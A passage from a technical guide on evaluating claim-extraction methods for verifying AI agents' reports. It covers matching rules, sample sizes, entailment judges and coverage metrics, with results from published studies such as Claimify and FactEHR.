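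Chausson and Ross instead graded each of the annotator's claims as matched, partial or missing. They also recorded whether a partial match was more general than the annotator's claim, more specific, or merely related. For the election tweets, 29% of the annotator's claims had an exact match and 27% a partial one, so recall was either 29% or 56%, depending on whether partial matches counted. For the World Cup tweets, 23% had an exact match and 40% a partial one. Some claims may have been missing because the prompt asked the model for the main claims across a batch, while the annotator began by listing every claim in each tweet.

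The login-bug example shows the same effect. A strict rule accepts only the extractor's two faithful claims, and a lenient rule also accepts the two distorted ones. The table gives recall and F1 under each rule, with and without the prediction about the staging script on the reference list.

| Reference list | Matching rule | Reference claims found | Extracted claims matched | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
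| All six claims | Strict | 2 of 6 (33%) | 2 of 5 | 36% |
| All six claims | Lenient | 4 of 6 (67%) | 4 of 5 | 73% |
| Prediction excluded | Strict | 2 of 5 (40%) | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| Prediction excluded | Lenient | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 5 | 60% |

The extractor's output is the same in every row. The strict rule better predicts what a checker will do, since a checker given "All tests pass" will look for the wrong evidence. The lenient rule better shows whether the extractor noticed a statement at all. Keeping the three grades lets a reader calculate the score under either rule. For agents' reports, a fourth grade for claims that have become more certain would also help. "Works" is neither more general nor more specific than "should work", and calling it "related" hides the added certainty.

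Matching gets harder when the two lists divide the text differently. An extractor might return "The agent fixed the login bug and updated the tests" as one claim where the reference list has two. A rule that pairs each extracted claim with at most one reference claim would then wrongly count the other reference claim as dropped. The extractor might also split the claim about the auth tests into "The auth module has 14 tests" and "All tests in the auth module pass". Together they convey the reference claim, but neither does so alone, so a strict one-to-one rule would wrongly record one dropped claim and two unmatched ones.

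Yue and colleagues use one-to-one matching, but they first split compound statements and merge duplicates, which handles the first case. Chausson and Ross evidently let one extracted claim match several reference claims, since 190 of the annotator's claims in the election data had a full or partial match but the model had returned only 165 claims.

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) saw the effect of finer splitting when they tested *PaperTrail*, a tool that compares chatbot answers with scientific papers. They could find no benchmark with complete lists of small, separate claims from scientific texts, so they used 50 biomedical abstracts in which people had marked whole sentences as claims. A program counted an extracted claim as matched if its similarity to any reference claim exceeded 0.9 on a scale where 1 is identical. The extractor found 88% of the reference claims, but only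 63% of its own claims had a match. The researchers looked at the unmatched claims and found that most were valid. Treating every unmatched claim as invented would have given an invention rate of 37%, most of it an artefact of the reference list.

Similarity scores can also miss distorted claims. "The script works on staging" and "The script should work on staging" share nearly all their words, so a similarity threshold would probably accept the pair. Yue and colleagues use similarity only to find candidates, which is safer.

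Their matching still made mistakes. In an audit of 600 candidate pairs, 96.4% of the accepted matches were correct, and the procedure found 94.1% of the true matches. At that rate, even a perfect extractor would appear to miss about 6% of the reference claims, and about 6% of its claims would appear to match nothing. We might expect a good extractor to invent fewer claims than that. A statistical correction for known judge error can help with totals, but a person should check each unmatched claim against the report before anyone calls it invented.

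Whether a claim counts as invented also depends on how much text it is compared with. When Chausson and Ross checked whether individual tweets expressed the claims the model had matched to them, 12% to 13% of the pairings were wrong. Usually the claim went beyond the tweet, as when the model matched "FIFA is corrupt" to a tweet that blamed FIFA for enabling a situation. Yet every extracted claim fit at least one tweet in its batch, so by that broader test the model had invented nothing. Someone checking claims extracted from an agent's report has to make a similar choice between the sentence a claim came from and the whole report. The whole report is better for deciding whether a claim is invented, but the source sentence is more useful for finding out what went wrong.

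### How many claims to check

An error rate from a small sample can be far from the true rate. In the login-bug example, one of five extracted claims was invented, which is 20%. The textbook margin of error, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, runs from −15% to 55%, and a negative error rate is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this and works better for small samples and rare errors. If *k* of *n* claims are wrong, the 95% interval is approximately:

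(k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)) ÷ (n + 3.84)

For one error in five claims, the interval is 4% to 62%, so the example shows almost nothing about the extractor's usual behaviour. For six errors in 200 claims, the observed rate is 3% and the interval is 1.4% to 6.4%, so the true rate could still be 2% or 5%.

When a check finds no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the true error rate. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent claims is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/n. The hand check in *VetScore* found no invented claims in 120 segments, so the rate could still be as high as 2.5% of segments. The raters in *Drift Inspector* caught all 44 planted errors, but a majority of the raters might still miss up to about 7% of errors of that kind.

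These formulas assume that each claim is an independent piece of evidence, which claims from one report are not. If an agent writes in clipped fragments or uses "it" for three different files, the extractor may get several claims from that report wrong for the same reason. One hundred claims from five reports therefore provide less information than one hundred claims from fifty reports. A standard estimate of the loss is the design effect:

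design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the average number of claims per report, and *ρ* (rho) measures how strongly errors cluster within reports. It is 0 if one error in a report makes another no more likely, and 1 if all the claims in a report are right or wrong together. Dividing the number of claims by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent claims. Even weak clustering matters for long texts. With 122 claims per paper, as in the FactReview lists, a *ρ* of only 0.02 would produce a design effect of about 3.4, so 7,300 claims would be equivalent to about 2,100 independent ones.

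The bootstrap gives an interval without an estimate of *ρ*. The evaluator draws reports at random from the sample, putting each one back after drawing it, until there are as many as in the original sample. The evaluator includes all the claims from a report each time it is drawn, then calculates the error rate. After repeating this thousands of times, the evaluator takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Drawing individual claims instead would break up the clusters and usually make the interval too narrow.

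Yue and colleagues resampled whole papers 20,000 times in their study of human reviewers. They kept each paper's results for all the conditions together, so that an unusually difficult paper affected every condition in the same resample. Karimov and colleagues also resampled whole papers, 2,000 times, to test the trends they found in research topics. The bootstrap fails when the sample has no errors, because every resample will also have none and the interval will run from zero to zero. In that case the rule of three is still usable if *n* is the number of claims divided by the design effect.

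Now suppose a team wants to compare two extractors, one of which invents 2% of its claims and the other 5%. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent claims it needs from each extractor is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.05 − 0.02)² ≈ 585

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If each report yields five claims and *ρ* is 0.1, the design effect is 1.4. The team then needs about 819 claims from each extractor, or 164 reports. Both extractors can work on the same 164 reports, which gives the team about 1,640 extracted claims to check. Using the same reports usually makes the comparison somewhat more precise than this calculation assumes, because reports that are hard for one extractor are often hard for the other.

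*ρ* here is a guess, so the team should estimate it from a pilot sample before paying for the full annotation. If *ρ* were 0.3, the team would need 258 reports.

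## Measuring invented claims with entailment checks

Counting invented claims takes less preparation than counting dropped ones, because it doesn't require a list of reference claims. A judge, usually a language model, reads the report alongside each extracted claim and decides whether the report entails it. The score is:

entailed share = extracted claims that the source entails ÷ all extracted claims

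Researchers usually treat the share of extracted claims that are not entailed as the rate at which an extractor invents claims, although that share also includes distorted claims.

The judge has to check whether the text supports a claim, regardless of whether the claim is true. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text that calls Charles Babbage a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic. Babbage was English, but "Charles Babbage was French" is a correct extraction from that text, while "Charles Babbage was an engineer" is an error because the text doesn't mention engineering. For the same reason, the judge shouldn't see an agent's action log. If an agent ran a spell-checker but didn't mention it in its report, the claim "the agent ran a spell-checker" is invented even though it is true.

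The direction of the test also matters, because the judge can catch inventions only by checking whether the source entails the claim. Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026), in *From Articles to Premises*, rewrote sentences from fact-checking articles so that they could stand alone, then checked whether each rewritten sentence entailed the original. The rewrite "Volodymyr Zelenskyy took office as President of Ukraine in May 2019", for instance, entails the original "He took office in 2019". This check catches information lost in rewriting, but not information added. If the model had made up the month, the rewrite would still entail the original.

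Sahitaj and colleagues also noticed that a near-copy of a sentence easily passes an entailment test, so they multiply each score by the share of the rewritten sentence's words that don't come from the original. This suits their goal of rewarding added context, but it would be a bad rule for agents' reports, where an exact copy of "I did not change the database schema" would score zero.

### How much text counts as the source

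Suppose an agent writes, "The export job timed out twice. I raised the limit and it finished in four minutes." A good extractor might return "The export job finished in four minutes after the agent raised the limit." The agent's second sentence alone doesn't entail this claim, because it doesn't say what "it" is. A judge that reads only that sentence will wrongly mark the claim as invented. Adding the previous sentence fixes this case, but if the agent had named the job three paragraphs earlier, the judge would need the whole report.

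Metropolitansky and Larson gave their judge the user's question and as much of the answer as the extractor had used, so it compared SAFE's claims with the entire answer and DnD's with a single paragraph. This avoids penalizing SAFE for details it correctly took from a distant sentence. But the methods were not tested in quite the same way, because a longer source is more likely to contain support for a claim.

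Other researchers check every claim against the same type of source text. Wanner and colleagues compare each claim with its original sentence, which is fair because the methods they tested were given only that sentence. In *FactEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) compare facts extracted from hospital records with the whole clinical note.

An agent's report is usually short enough for the judge to read whole, and the judge can also read the user's request. The request helps with replies like "Both are fixed", where only the request names the two bugs. But it can also lead the judge to accept details that the agent never reported. If a user asks for a login fix that works in Safari and the agent replies "I fixed the login bug", the extractor might return "The agent fixed the login bug in Safari". A judge that reads both texts could pass this claim, although the reply doesn't mention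 Safari.

### Results for four extractors

Metropolitansky and Larson ran the four methods on the same 396 Copilot answers. The table also gives approximate failure counts, calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Claims judged | Entailed | Claims not entailed | Failures per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 59 | 0.1 |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 124 | 0.3 |
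| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 775 | 2.0 |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 3,021 | 7.6 |

DnD's failure rate is about 11 times Claimify's, but it produces 24 times as many failures because it also returns more than twice as many claims. For each failure, the checker may search for evidence of something the writer never said and then count it as the writer's error. The checker would receive seven or eight such claims per answer from DnD and about one every three answers from Claimify.

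The difference between Claimify and VeriScore could easily be due to chance (p = 0.145). All the other differences are statistically significant. VeriScore produces the fewest false leads partly because it returns the fewest claims, and it captures much less of the checkable content.

These figures leave out some of the extractors' worst output. Before the test, Metropolitansky and Larson removed sentence fragments, questions, lead-ins to lists and bare references, along with any claims the methods had extracted from them. The filtering excluded about 1,400 of SAFE's claims and 1,300 of DnD's, but only 127 of Claimify's and 55 of VeriScore's. In ordinary use, those claims would reach the checker. Agents' reports are full of headings and list items that aren't full sentences, so an evaluator who follows this procedure should also publish the number of claims removed.

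These rates also come from chatbot answers. Claims may be harder to extract accurately from agents' writing, since 33 of 171 items extracted from coding agents' plans were unsupported.

### How reliable the judge was

The judge in this comparison was GPT-4o, using a prompt that Metropolitansky and Larson wrote. To test the judge, they drew 20 claims from each method and labelled all 80 without looking at its answers. Their labels differed from the judge's on five claims.

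They had first tried an entailment model, a much smaller model that other researchers had trained to label pairs of texts as entailed, contradictory or neutral. When this model was given only the source sentence and the claim, its labels differed from theirs on 32 of the 80. In one case, the sentence was "However, it was not implemented until 1998" and the claim was that the programming language Plankalkül was not implemented until 1998. The previous sentence made clear what "it" referred to, but the model wasn't given that sentence. If the model had wrongly failed 32 in every 80 of Claimify's claims, Claimify would have appeared to have nearly 5,000 failures instead of 124.

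Giving the model the question and context reduced the disagreements to 12. But the model could read only 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, so the researchers often had to cut the text, which risked removing the sentence that supported the claim. The model also struggled with claims that combined information from several places. A long agent report would cause both problems.

GPT-4o also had some trouble with combined information. In two of its five errors, it rejected a good claim because the source sentence didn't contain every detail, even though the context supplied the rest. One of these claims summarized how flamenco went from being considered vulgar to being a symbol of Spanish identity.

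In the other three errors, it passed claims that the text didn't entail:

- An answer mentioned the Curiosity rover, and the extractor called it "NASA's Curiosity rover". The answer hadn't mentioned NASA.
- An answer said that some critics disliked the Eiffel Tower, which was built for the 1889 World's Fair. The extracted claim was about critics "present at" the fair.
- An answer said that "these technologies" could make healthcare more affordable, meaning digital ones such as telemedicine. The extractor applied this to a list of eight fields and products, including brain mapping and smart pills.

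GPT-4o made five errors in 80 judgments, but a low error count was easy to achieve because nearly all the claims were entailed. The failure rates in the table suggest that it failed about three of the 80 claims. If it failed exactly three, two were the false alarms described above and one was a real failure. It also passed three real failures, so it would have caught one of four. A judge that passed every claim would then have made four errors, one fewer than GPT-4o.

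The actual number of failed claims may have been higher, which would make GPT-4o look better. Even so, a random sample of 80 contains too few bad claims to show how well a judge catches them. A better validation set would include many claims known to be wrong, either planted by the evaluator or chosen from those another judge rejected.

Judge errors matter most when the extractor is good. Suppose that a share *t* of the claims is truly not entailed, and that the judge misses a share *m* of those and wrongly fails a share *f* of the good ones. The failure rate it reports is:

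reported failure rate = t × (1 − m) + (1 − t) × f

With *t* at 1%, *m* at 30% and *f* at 1%, the judge's reported failure rate is 1.7%, and more than half of the claims it fails are good. If *t* is 10%, the reported rate is 7.9%, and only about one in nine of the failed claims is good. So GPT-4o's results are good enough to show that DnD does worse than Claimify, but not to determine whether Claimify's true failure rate is 0.5% or 2%. A person could remove the false alarms by checking the 124 failed claims in an afternoon, but finding the failures that the judge missed would require sampling from the claims it passed.

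### Judges that differ from the extractor

GPT-4o both extracted the claims and judged them, which can hide errors. In the NASA example, a model that adds "NASA's" from its own knowledge when extracting a claim may fail to detect, when judging it, that the text never mentioned NASA.

Using one model for every step is still common. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compares several fact-checking methods, using GPT-5.4 to both extract and verify claims. In FactEHR, Munnangi and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge facts extracted by four models, including GPT-4o itself. But they also had clinical experts label 1,036 of the 987,266 text pairs, a much larger check than Metropolitansky and Larson's 80 claims. They found that an older trained model, RoBERTa, was consistently worse than GPT-4o at judging entailment.

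*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer extractors on reviewers' comments on scientific papers. It used a different measure, precision, which is the share of extracted claims that match a reference claim. The small model it chose, Qwen3-4B, had a precision of 0.889. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini scored higher overall, mostly because they found more of the reference claims. People agreed with the judge that did the matching 89.3% of the time. Their rate of disagreement is about the same as Qwen3-4B's share of unmatched claims, so these figures don't show how often any of the three models invented claims.

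The same researchers tried three ready-made entailment models on the later step of checking reviewers' claims against the paper. All three scored below 0.24 out of 1 on macro-F1, an average across the four possible verdicts. This task differs from checking an extractor, but both involve comparing a short claim with passages from a long document, so the result is another reason to avoid these models for long reports.

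*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) does use separate models. It scores machine-written explanations of motor races against race data, and compares these automatic scores with scores from GPT-5.5, which took no part in extracting the claims. Over 120 explanations, the two sets of scores correlated only moderately (0.55), although some of the difference may come from the verification step.

None of these studies repeats the Claimify comparison with a newer judge. Doing so would take fairly little work, since Metropolitansky and Larson published their prompts. In the most useful version, models from two other companies would judge the same claims, and people would review every claim on which the judges disagreed.

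### DecompScore and DecMetrics

Before Claimify, Wanner and colleagues measured how often sentences supported the claims extracted from them. They took 500 biographies written by each of 12 language models and split the sentences into claims in several ways, mostly by giving GPT-3.5 different prompts. A version of LLaMA then judged whether each sentence supported its claims. On average, the sentences supported between 86.0% and 98.1% of the claims, depending on the splitting method.

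Their main measure, DecompScore, is the average number of supported claims per biography. It rewards a method for finding many claims as well as for staying faithful to the text, and the two can pull in different directions:

| Method | Claims per biography | DecompScore | Share supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wanner and colleagues' own prompt | 43.5 | 42.3 | 96.0% |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 97.2% |
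| PredPatt, a grammar-based method | 33.2 | 29.2 | 86.0% |
| WiCE's prompt | 20.2 | 20.0 | 98.1% |

(Wanner and colleagues averaged the shares across the 12 models, so they differ slightly from the second number divided by the first.)

WiCE's prompt had the highest share of supported claims but the lowest DecompScore, because it split sentences less finely. PredPatt's DecompScore was much higher, even though it produced about four unsupported claims per biography, compared with 0.2 for WiCE's prompt. One of PredPatt's claims, from a sentence about John Nash's two degrees, was "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". DecompScore is the wrong measure for a team that wants to avoid attributing invented claims to agents, since that team would prefer WiCE's prompt. An extractor can also raise its score by stating one fact in three ways, which counts as three claims.

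The share of supported claims also depended on which model had written the biography. For FActScore's prompt, it ranged from about 90% to over 99%. Part of this range may be explained by responses that apologized for having no information about the person instead of giving a biography, because the extractors split those into claims too. An extractor that works well on one agent's reports may therefore do worse on another's.

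Wanner and colleagues checked their judge against a trained entailment model, and the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.998. The same model later did badly in Metropolitansky and Larson's test, but its task here was easier because the extractors had used only the sentence it was reading. The correlation also compares averages for whole methods, and a method that returns twice as many claims will usually have about twice as many supported ones under any reasonable judge. It is therefore weak evidence that the two judges agreed on individual claims.

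Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, scores extractors in three ways. Correctness is the entailed share under another name. For *n* claims extracted from an original text, it is:

correctness = (number of claims the original text supports) ÷ n

Completeness is a model's estimate of the probability that the claims, taken together, cover the original text. Semantic entropy measures variety. A program groups claims that entail one another, then calculates:

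semantic entropy = −Σ P(C) × log P(C)

Here *P(C)* is the share of claims in group *C*. If every claim repeats the same point, there is one group and the entropy is zero. Four unrelated claims form four groups, for an entropy of about 1.39. Huang added this score to detect extractors that return the original text, which do very well on correctness and completeness but have zero entropy.

To calculate the scores, Huang trained a small model on examples made from Wikipedia summaries. It was 99.1% accurate on similar examples, but only 83% and 72% on two standard entailment datasets, where most of the ready-made models scored between 92% and 95%. Its training examples of unsupported claims came from other parts of the same summary, which should help it catch a claim about the wrong subject, but probably not one missing the word "should".

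By this measure, Qwen3-32B scored 94.8% for correctness, Mistral-NeMo-12B 80.1%, and Llama-3.2-3B 10.8%. Huang's own small extractors scored about 99%. But the texts in the benchmark contained only about 1.5 claims on average, so an extractor could often do well by leaving the text almost unchanged.

### Sorting the failures by hand

In the login-bug example, the report entails two of the five extracted claims, or 40%. Two of the other three, "All tests pass" and "The migration script works on staging", come from real statements in the report but leave out a qualifier. Only "The agent ran the full test suite" has no source in the report. The invention rate is therefore 20%, and using the 60% failure rate in its place would overstate it by a factor of three.

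Published rates probably have the same problem. Metropolitansky and Larson found that claims usually failed because the extractor had added outside knowledge or drawn an invalid inference. Both errors often start from something in the text, as did all three bad claims that GPT-4o passed. If so, extractors may rarely make up a claim from nothing, and much of the 1% to 11% in their comparison would count as distortion here. Sorting even 50 failed claims from agents' reports would show whether that is true. It would also help in fixing extractors, since one that drops qualifiers needs different instructions from one that adds background facts.

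An entailment check also passes claims that are too trivial to be worth checking. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a sentence about California's ban on plastic bags entails "California exists". An extractor could get "The auth module has tests" and "There was a login bug" from the example report. If it added five such claims, the report would entail seven of the ten claims, and the score would rise from 40% to 70% with the same three errors still on the list.

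Some claims pass an entailment check even though they leave out the most important part of a statement. Munnangi and colleagues give an example from a scan report, "Left pleural effusion increased from prior scan", where a pleural effusion is a build-up of fluid around the lung. The sentence entails "There is a pleural effusion on the left side", so this claim passes, but a doctor would mainly want to know that the effusion had grown.

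An extractor can also get a high score by returning very few claims. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* describes the same weakness in scores for machine-written explanations, where a model can avoid errors by leaving out most of the facts. To fix this, the paper counts how many of the relevant facts the explanation states correctly and combines that with the error-based score. For an extractor, the equivalent measure is the share of the report's claims that it extracts.

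## Measuring dropped claims with coverage checks

Coverage checks test whether each part of the report appears in the extractor's list of claims. Metropolitansky and Larson measure coverage by sentence and by element, illustrating the difference with "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes." Suppose one extractor returns "The American flag is iconic" and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes", while another returns separate claims giving the number of stars and the number of stripes. They tie on sentence-level coverage because both extracted something from a sentence that contains a fact. The second scores higher on element-level coverage because the first dropped both numbers and kept an opinion.

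### Counting by sentence and by element

For the sentence-level test, people label each sentence as containing a factual claim or not. The extractor is right if it returns at least one claim from a sentence that has one, or nothing from a sentence that doesn't. In the login-bug example, all four sentences contain a claim, and the extractor returned at least one claim from each sentence except the one about the database schema. Its sentence-level recall is three out of four, or 75%.

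Once the labels exist, a program can score this test. Without labels, a program can still list the sentences from which the model extracted no claims. For a typical agent report, a person can read that list in a minute or two.

The element-level test needs a language model for two steps. In Metropolitansky and Larson's version, GPT-4o first splits each sentence into elements and labels each element verifiable or unverifiable. It then reads the extracted claims and decides whether they state the element outright, only imply it, or leave it out. Every extractor faces the same list of elements. The scoring works like this:

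| | Claims state it | Claims only imply it | Claims leave it out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verifiable element | True positive | True positive | False negative |
| Unverifiable element | False positive | True negative | True negative |

The scores follow from the counts:

element recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

element precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

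specificity = true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives)

Metropolitansky and Larson score the middle column in the extractor's favor in both rows. Suppose an agent writes, "I removed duplicate code from the login module, which makes it much easier to read." Only the removal is verifiable. If the extractor returns just "The agent removed duplicate code from the login module", a judge might think the claim implies better readability. Metropolitansky and Larson don't count that as an error, because the implication may be accidental. They count an error only if the list contains something like "The login module is much easier to read."

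The table below applies the test to the login-bug report. It treats the prediction about staging as unverifiable, as Claimify does.

| Element | Verifiable? | What the extractor returned | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent fixed the login bug | Yes | The same claim | True positive |
| The agent updated the tests | Yes | The same claim | True positive |
| All 14 tests in the auth module pass | Yes | All tests pass | False negative |
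| The agent did not change the database schema | Yes | Nothing | False negative |
| The migration script should work on staging | No | The migration script works on staging | False positive |
| The agent could not run the script on staging | Yes | Nothing | False negative |

Element recall is two out of five, or 40%, much lower than the 75% the same list scored by sentence. Element precision is two out of three.

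The third row is a judgement call. "All tests pass" implies that the auth tests pass, but it gives neither the number nor the module. The worked examples in the judge's prompt are strict about missing details. In one, the element says that a company's success with a new line of scarves inspired its competitors. A claim that the company inspired its competitors doesn't cover this element because it leaves out the scarves. A more lenient judge would accept "All tests pass", and recall would rise to 60%.

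The fifth row shows a weakness in the test. If the scorer had treated predictions as verifiable, it would probably have counted "The migration script works on staging" as a true positive, because "works" implies "should work". The extractor would have received credit for capturing the sentence it distorted. Coverage checks will often pass overstatements, because a stronger claim usually implies the weaker one it replaced.

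The extractor's invented claim, "The agent ran the full test suite", matches no element, so it has no row in the table. Element precision can't detect inventions because it measures how much of the captured content was worth checking. An extractor could invent a dozen claims without lowering it.

The final row depends on the rule for admissions. If the judge treated "I could not run it there" as unverifiable, it would score the dropped admission as a true negative, and recall would rise from 40% to 50%.

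### High entailment with low coverage

Metropolitansky and Larson ran both tests on the four extractors from their entailment comparison. The first column repeats the entailed shares for comparison.

| Method | Claims entailed | Element recall | Element precision | Sentence recall | Sentence specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 96.7% | 93.9% | 88.3% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 98.6% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
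| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 81.7% | 99.5% | 6.5% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 81.2% | 99.6% | 2.7% |

Claimify and VeriScore tie on entailment, but VeriScore loses 44% of the verifiable elements and Claimify loses 12%. Coverage alone can also mislead. DnD has the highest element recall of the four methods, but about one in nine of its claims doesn't follow from the text.

Most of VeriScore's losses seem to come from sentences it skipped entirely. About 3,700 test sentences contained a factual claim, and VeriScore returned nothing from roughly 1,200 of them, compared with about 230 for Claimify. If skipped sentences had as many elements as the others, skipping alone would lower VeriScore's element recall by about 32 percentage points. The other 12 points or so would come from details lost within sentences it did use. A looser filter would therefore recover more than a better way of splitting sentences.

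Sentences from which an extractor takes no claims are a good place to look for dropped claims. Of the sentences VeriScore skipped in this way, 36% contained a claim, compared with about 10% for Claimify.

SAFE and DnD have the opposite fault. They extract claims from nearly every sentence, so their sentence recall is almost perfect. DnD produced claims from all but about 60 of the roughly 2,200 sentences that contained no factual claim.

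This makes F1 a poor guide to overall quality. The published accuracy figures imply that about 79% of the elements were verifiable. A program that restated every element, verifiable or not, would therefore have 100% recall, 79% precision and an F1 of 88%. That is higher than DnD (86.3%), SAFE (84.4%) and VeriScore (71.5%), and only Claimify (91.9%) scores better.

The best extractor for agents' reports depends on how much harm a missed claim could do. Checking an agent's opinions wastes a little money, but failing to check a false statement that a backup exists could be much worse. A team that can afford the extra checks might reasonably prefer SAFE's errors to VeriScore's, although Claimify matches SAFE's recall with far fewer useless claims.

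### How far to trust the element scores

All these figures come from one set of 396 chatbot answers. Metropolitansky and Larson first removed the sentences that Claimify had labelled too ambiguous to interpret, along with the fragments and similar text they had also left out of the entailment test, which left 5,900 of 6,490 sentences. Removing the ambiguous sentences helps Claimify, since they could otherwise count as misses, but probably not by much. Only about 70 sentences seem to have been removed for ambiguity alone. If all 70 contained a claim, counting them as misses would lower Claimify's sentence recall from 94% to about 92%.

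The second exclusion is larger, at about 1,100 sentences. To keep the element scores consistent with the human labels, the researchers used only the 81% of sentences where GPT-4o and the annotators agreed on whether there was anything verifiable. The disagreement over the rest suggests they were harder than average. Sentences that introduce or sum up a list were probably among them, since the element prompt lacks the annotators' rule that these usually contain no claim. Agents' reports have many such sentences, so an extractor's coverage of those reports could be well below the published rates.

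The test's prompts may also favour Claimify. Claimify's decomposition prompt shows how to split a sentence using an example about a sustainability leader whose organisation, CleanTech, works with technology companies. The test's prompts for extracting elements and judging coverage use almost the same sentence, and the six verifiable elements in the test's example answer closely match the six claims in Claimify's. Claimify therefore had a demonstration of how the test would divide a sentence, and the other extractors didn't. The size of this advantage is unknown, but it can't explain the whole gap with VeriScore, because DnD also lacked the example and had the highest element recall.

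Metropolitansky and Larson checked the elements for 80 sentences by hand and found that 76 met all their criteria. With a sample this small, the true share of sentences with faulty elements could be from about 2% to 12%. Two of the four faulty lists were incomplete. One was for a sentence saying that Google's policy of letting employees spend 20% of their time on their own projects had led to Gmail, Google News and Google Maps. The elements included the policy's existence and the products' popularity, but not the claim that the policy had led to the products. An extractor that dropped this claim would lose no points, because the test didn't check for it.

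For the 76 good sentences, the researchers reviewed 806 of GPT-4o's judgements about whether an element was covered. They disagreed with only 25, but in 24 of those GPT-4o had marked an element as covered when it wasn't. True recall is therefore probably a few points lower than the published figures.

Some of these mistakes came from combining small claims. One sentence said that music can stimulate the release of brain chemicals such as dopamine. The extracted claims said that music can stimulate the release of brain chemicals and that dopamine is a brain chemical. GPT-4o decided that these covered the original, although they leave open whether music can stimulate the release of dopamine. The same could happen if an agent's report said that the agent edited settings.yaml, and the extracted claims were "The agent edited a configuration file" and "settings.yaml is a configuration file". Methods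 that split sentences finely are more exposed to this error, so DnD's 92.2% may be more inflated than Claimify's 87.6%, but the researchers don't break the errors down by method.

A few elements also came from a neighbouring sentence. In an answer about the Nyishi, a people in India, one sentence covered where they live and the next covered their language and culture. GPT-4o listed the location as an element of the second sentence, but most extractors left it out of that sentence's claims because they had taken it from the first. Metropolitansky and Larson say such cases are rare. For short agent reports, the judge could avoid the problem by listing elements for the whole report at once.

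### Coverage of clinical notes

Munnangi and colleagues measured coverage in hospital records by reversing the entailment check. They gave a judge the whole list of extracted facts and checked whether the list entailed each sentence of the original note:

fact recall = sentences that the extracted facts entail ÷ all sentences in the note

Fact recall is stricter than either of Metropolitansky and Larson's tests, because one missing detail makes the whole sentence fail. In the login-bug example, only the first sentence passes. The extractor dropped the number of tests from the second, all of the third and the admission from the fourth. Fact recall is 25%, while the same list scored 40% by element and 75% by sentence. A claim that an extractor "covers 75% of the report" means very little without the unit of measurement.

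The clinical results show the same gap between accuracy and completeness. Depending on the type of note, between 97.0% and 98.5% of the facts GPT-4o extracted followed from the note, but those facts entailed only 78% to 89% of the note's sentences. That share was highest for nursing notes and close to 79% for the other three types. Facts extracted by Llama 3 8B, a small open model, entailed only 49% of the sentences in notes about medical procedures. On two longer types of note, the model produced facts for only about one sentence in five, partly because it sometimes got stuck repeating itself.

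Some of the sentences that failed were only stray numbers or units, so Munnangi and colleagues also calculated a weighted score. It gives these fragments no weight and gives other sentences more weight if they contain more facts. With this weighting, GPT-4o's recall on procedure notes rose from 78.7% to 92.4%. But the weights come from matching extracted facts to their most similar sentences. If a model's own facts set its weights, a sentence from which it extracted nothing would get no weight, and the omission would not lower the score. For agents' reports, it would be safer to take the weights from a reference list.

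Medical experts also reviewed 20 of the lists and judged only one to be complete. The models extracted more than 200 facts from some long notes and still missed content. For one chest X-ray report, all four models missed that the doctor had compared the image with an earlier one and that the report was final. An agent's report has similar details, such as whether a benchmark result is relative to the previous version or whether a document is still a draft.

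A recall of 79% is compatible with only one complete list in 20, because a single miss makes a list incomplete. If misses were independent, even an extractor that caught 99% of facts would capture all of 200 facts only about 13% of the time. For a short report with six elements, an extractor would capture all six about 45% of the time with Claimify's element recall and about 3% of the time with VeriScore's. These figures are rough because misses tend to cluster in badly written reports, but users should not assume that a list of verified claims covers the whole report.

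The judge, GPT-4o, also marked too many pairs as entailed. In a sample labelled by clinical experts, it found 96% of the true entailments, but 14% of the pairs it marked as entailed were not. The sample mixed coverage checks with entailment checks, so it doesn't give an error rate for coverage alone, but it is another reason to suspect that automatic coverage scores are too high.

### Some kinds of claim go missing more often

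An extractor can drop nearly every claim of one type without the average showing it. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (Kannan, Banafar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the documents that companies file before first selling shares to the public. Three people marked forward-looking claims in 50 filings, and the researchers kept the 5,066 passages marked by at least two people. They sorted these into five categories, then had ten language models look for the claims in the full filings. The table shows results for five of the models.

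| Model | Precision | Recall, all claims | Market opportunity | Financial growth | Product and technology | Social mission | Organization and culture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16% | 83% | 92% | 80% | 87% | 88% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15% | 73% | 80% | 72% | 77% | 79% | 45% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17% | 66% | 75% | 65% | 67% | 63% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 63% | 64% | 64% | 63% | 64% | 60% |
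| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 4% | 18% | 16% | 19% | 20% | 16% | 14% |

Recall ranged from 13.6% to 92.3% across models and categories. Nine of the ten models had their lowest recall on claims about organization and culture, such as plans for governance or executive pay. GPT-6 Luna, for example, missed a claim about the board's goal of preparing for changes in senior leadership.

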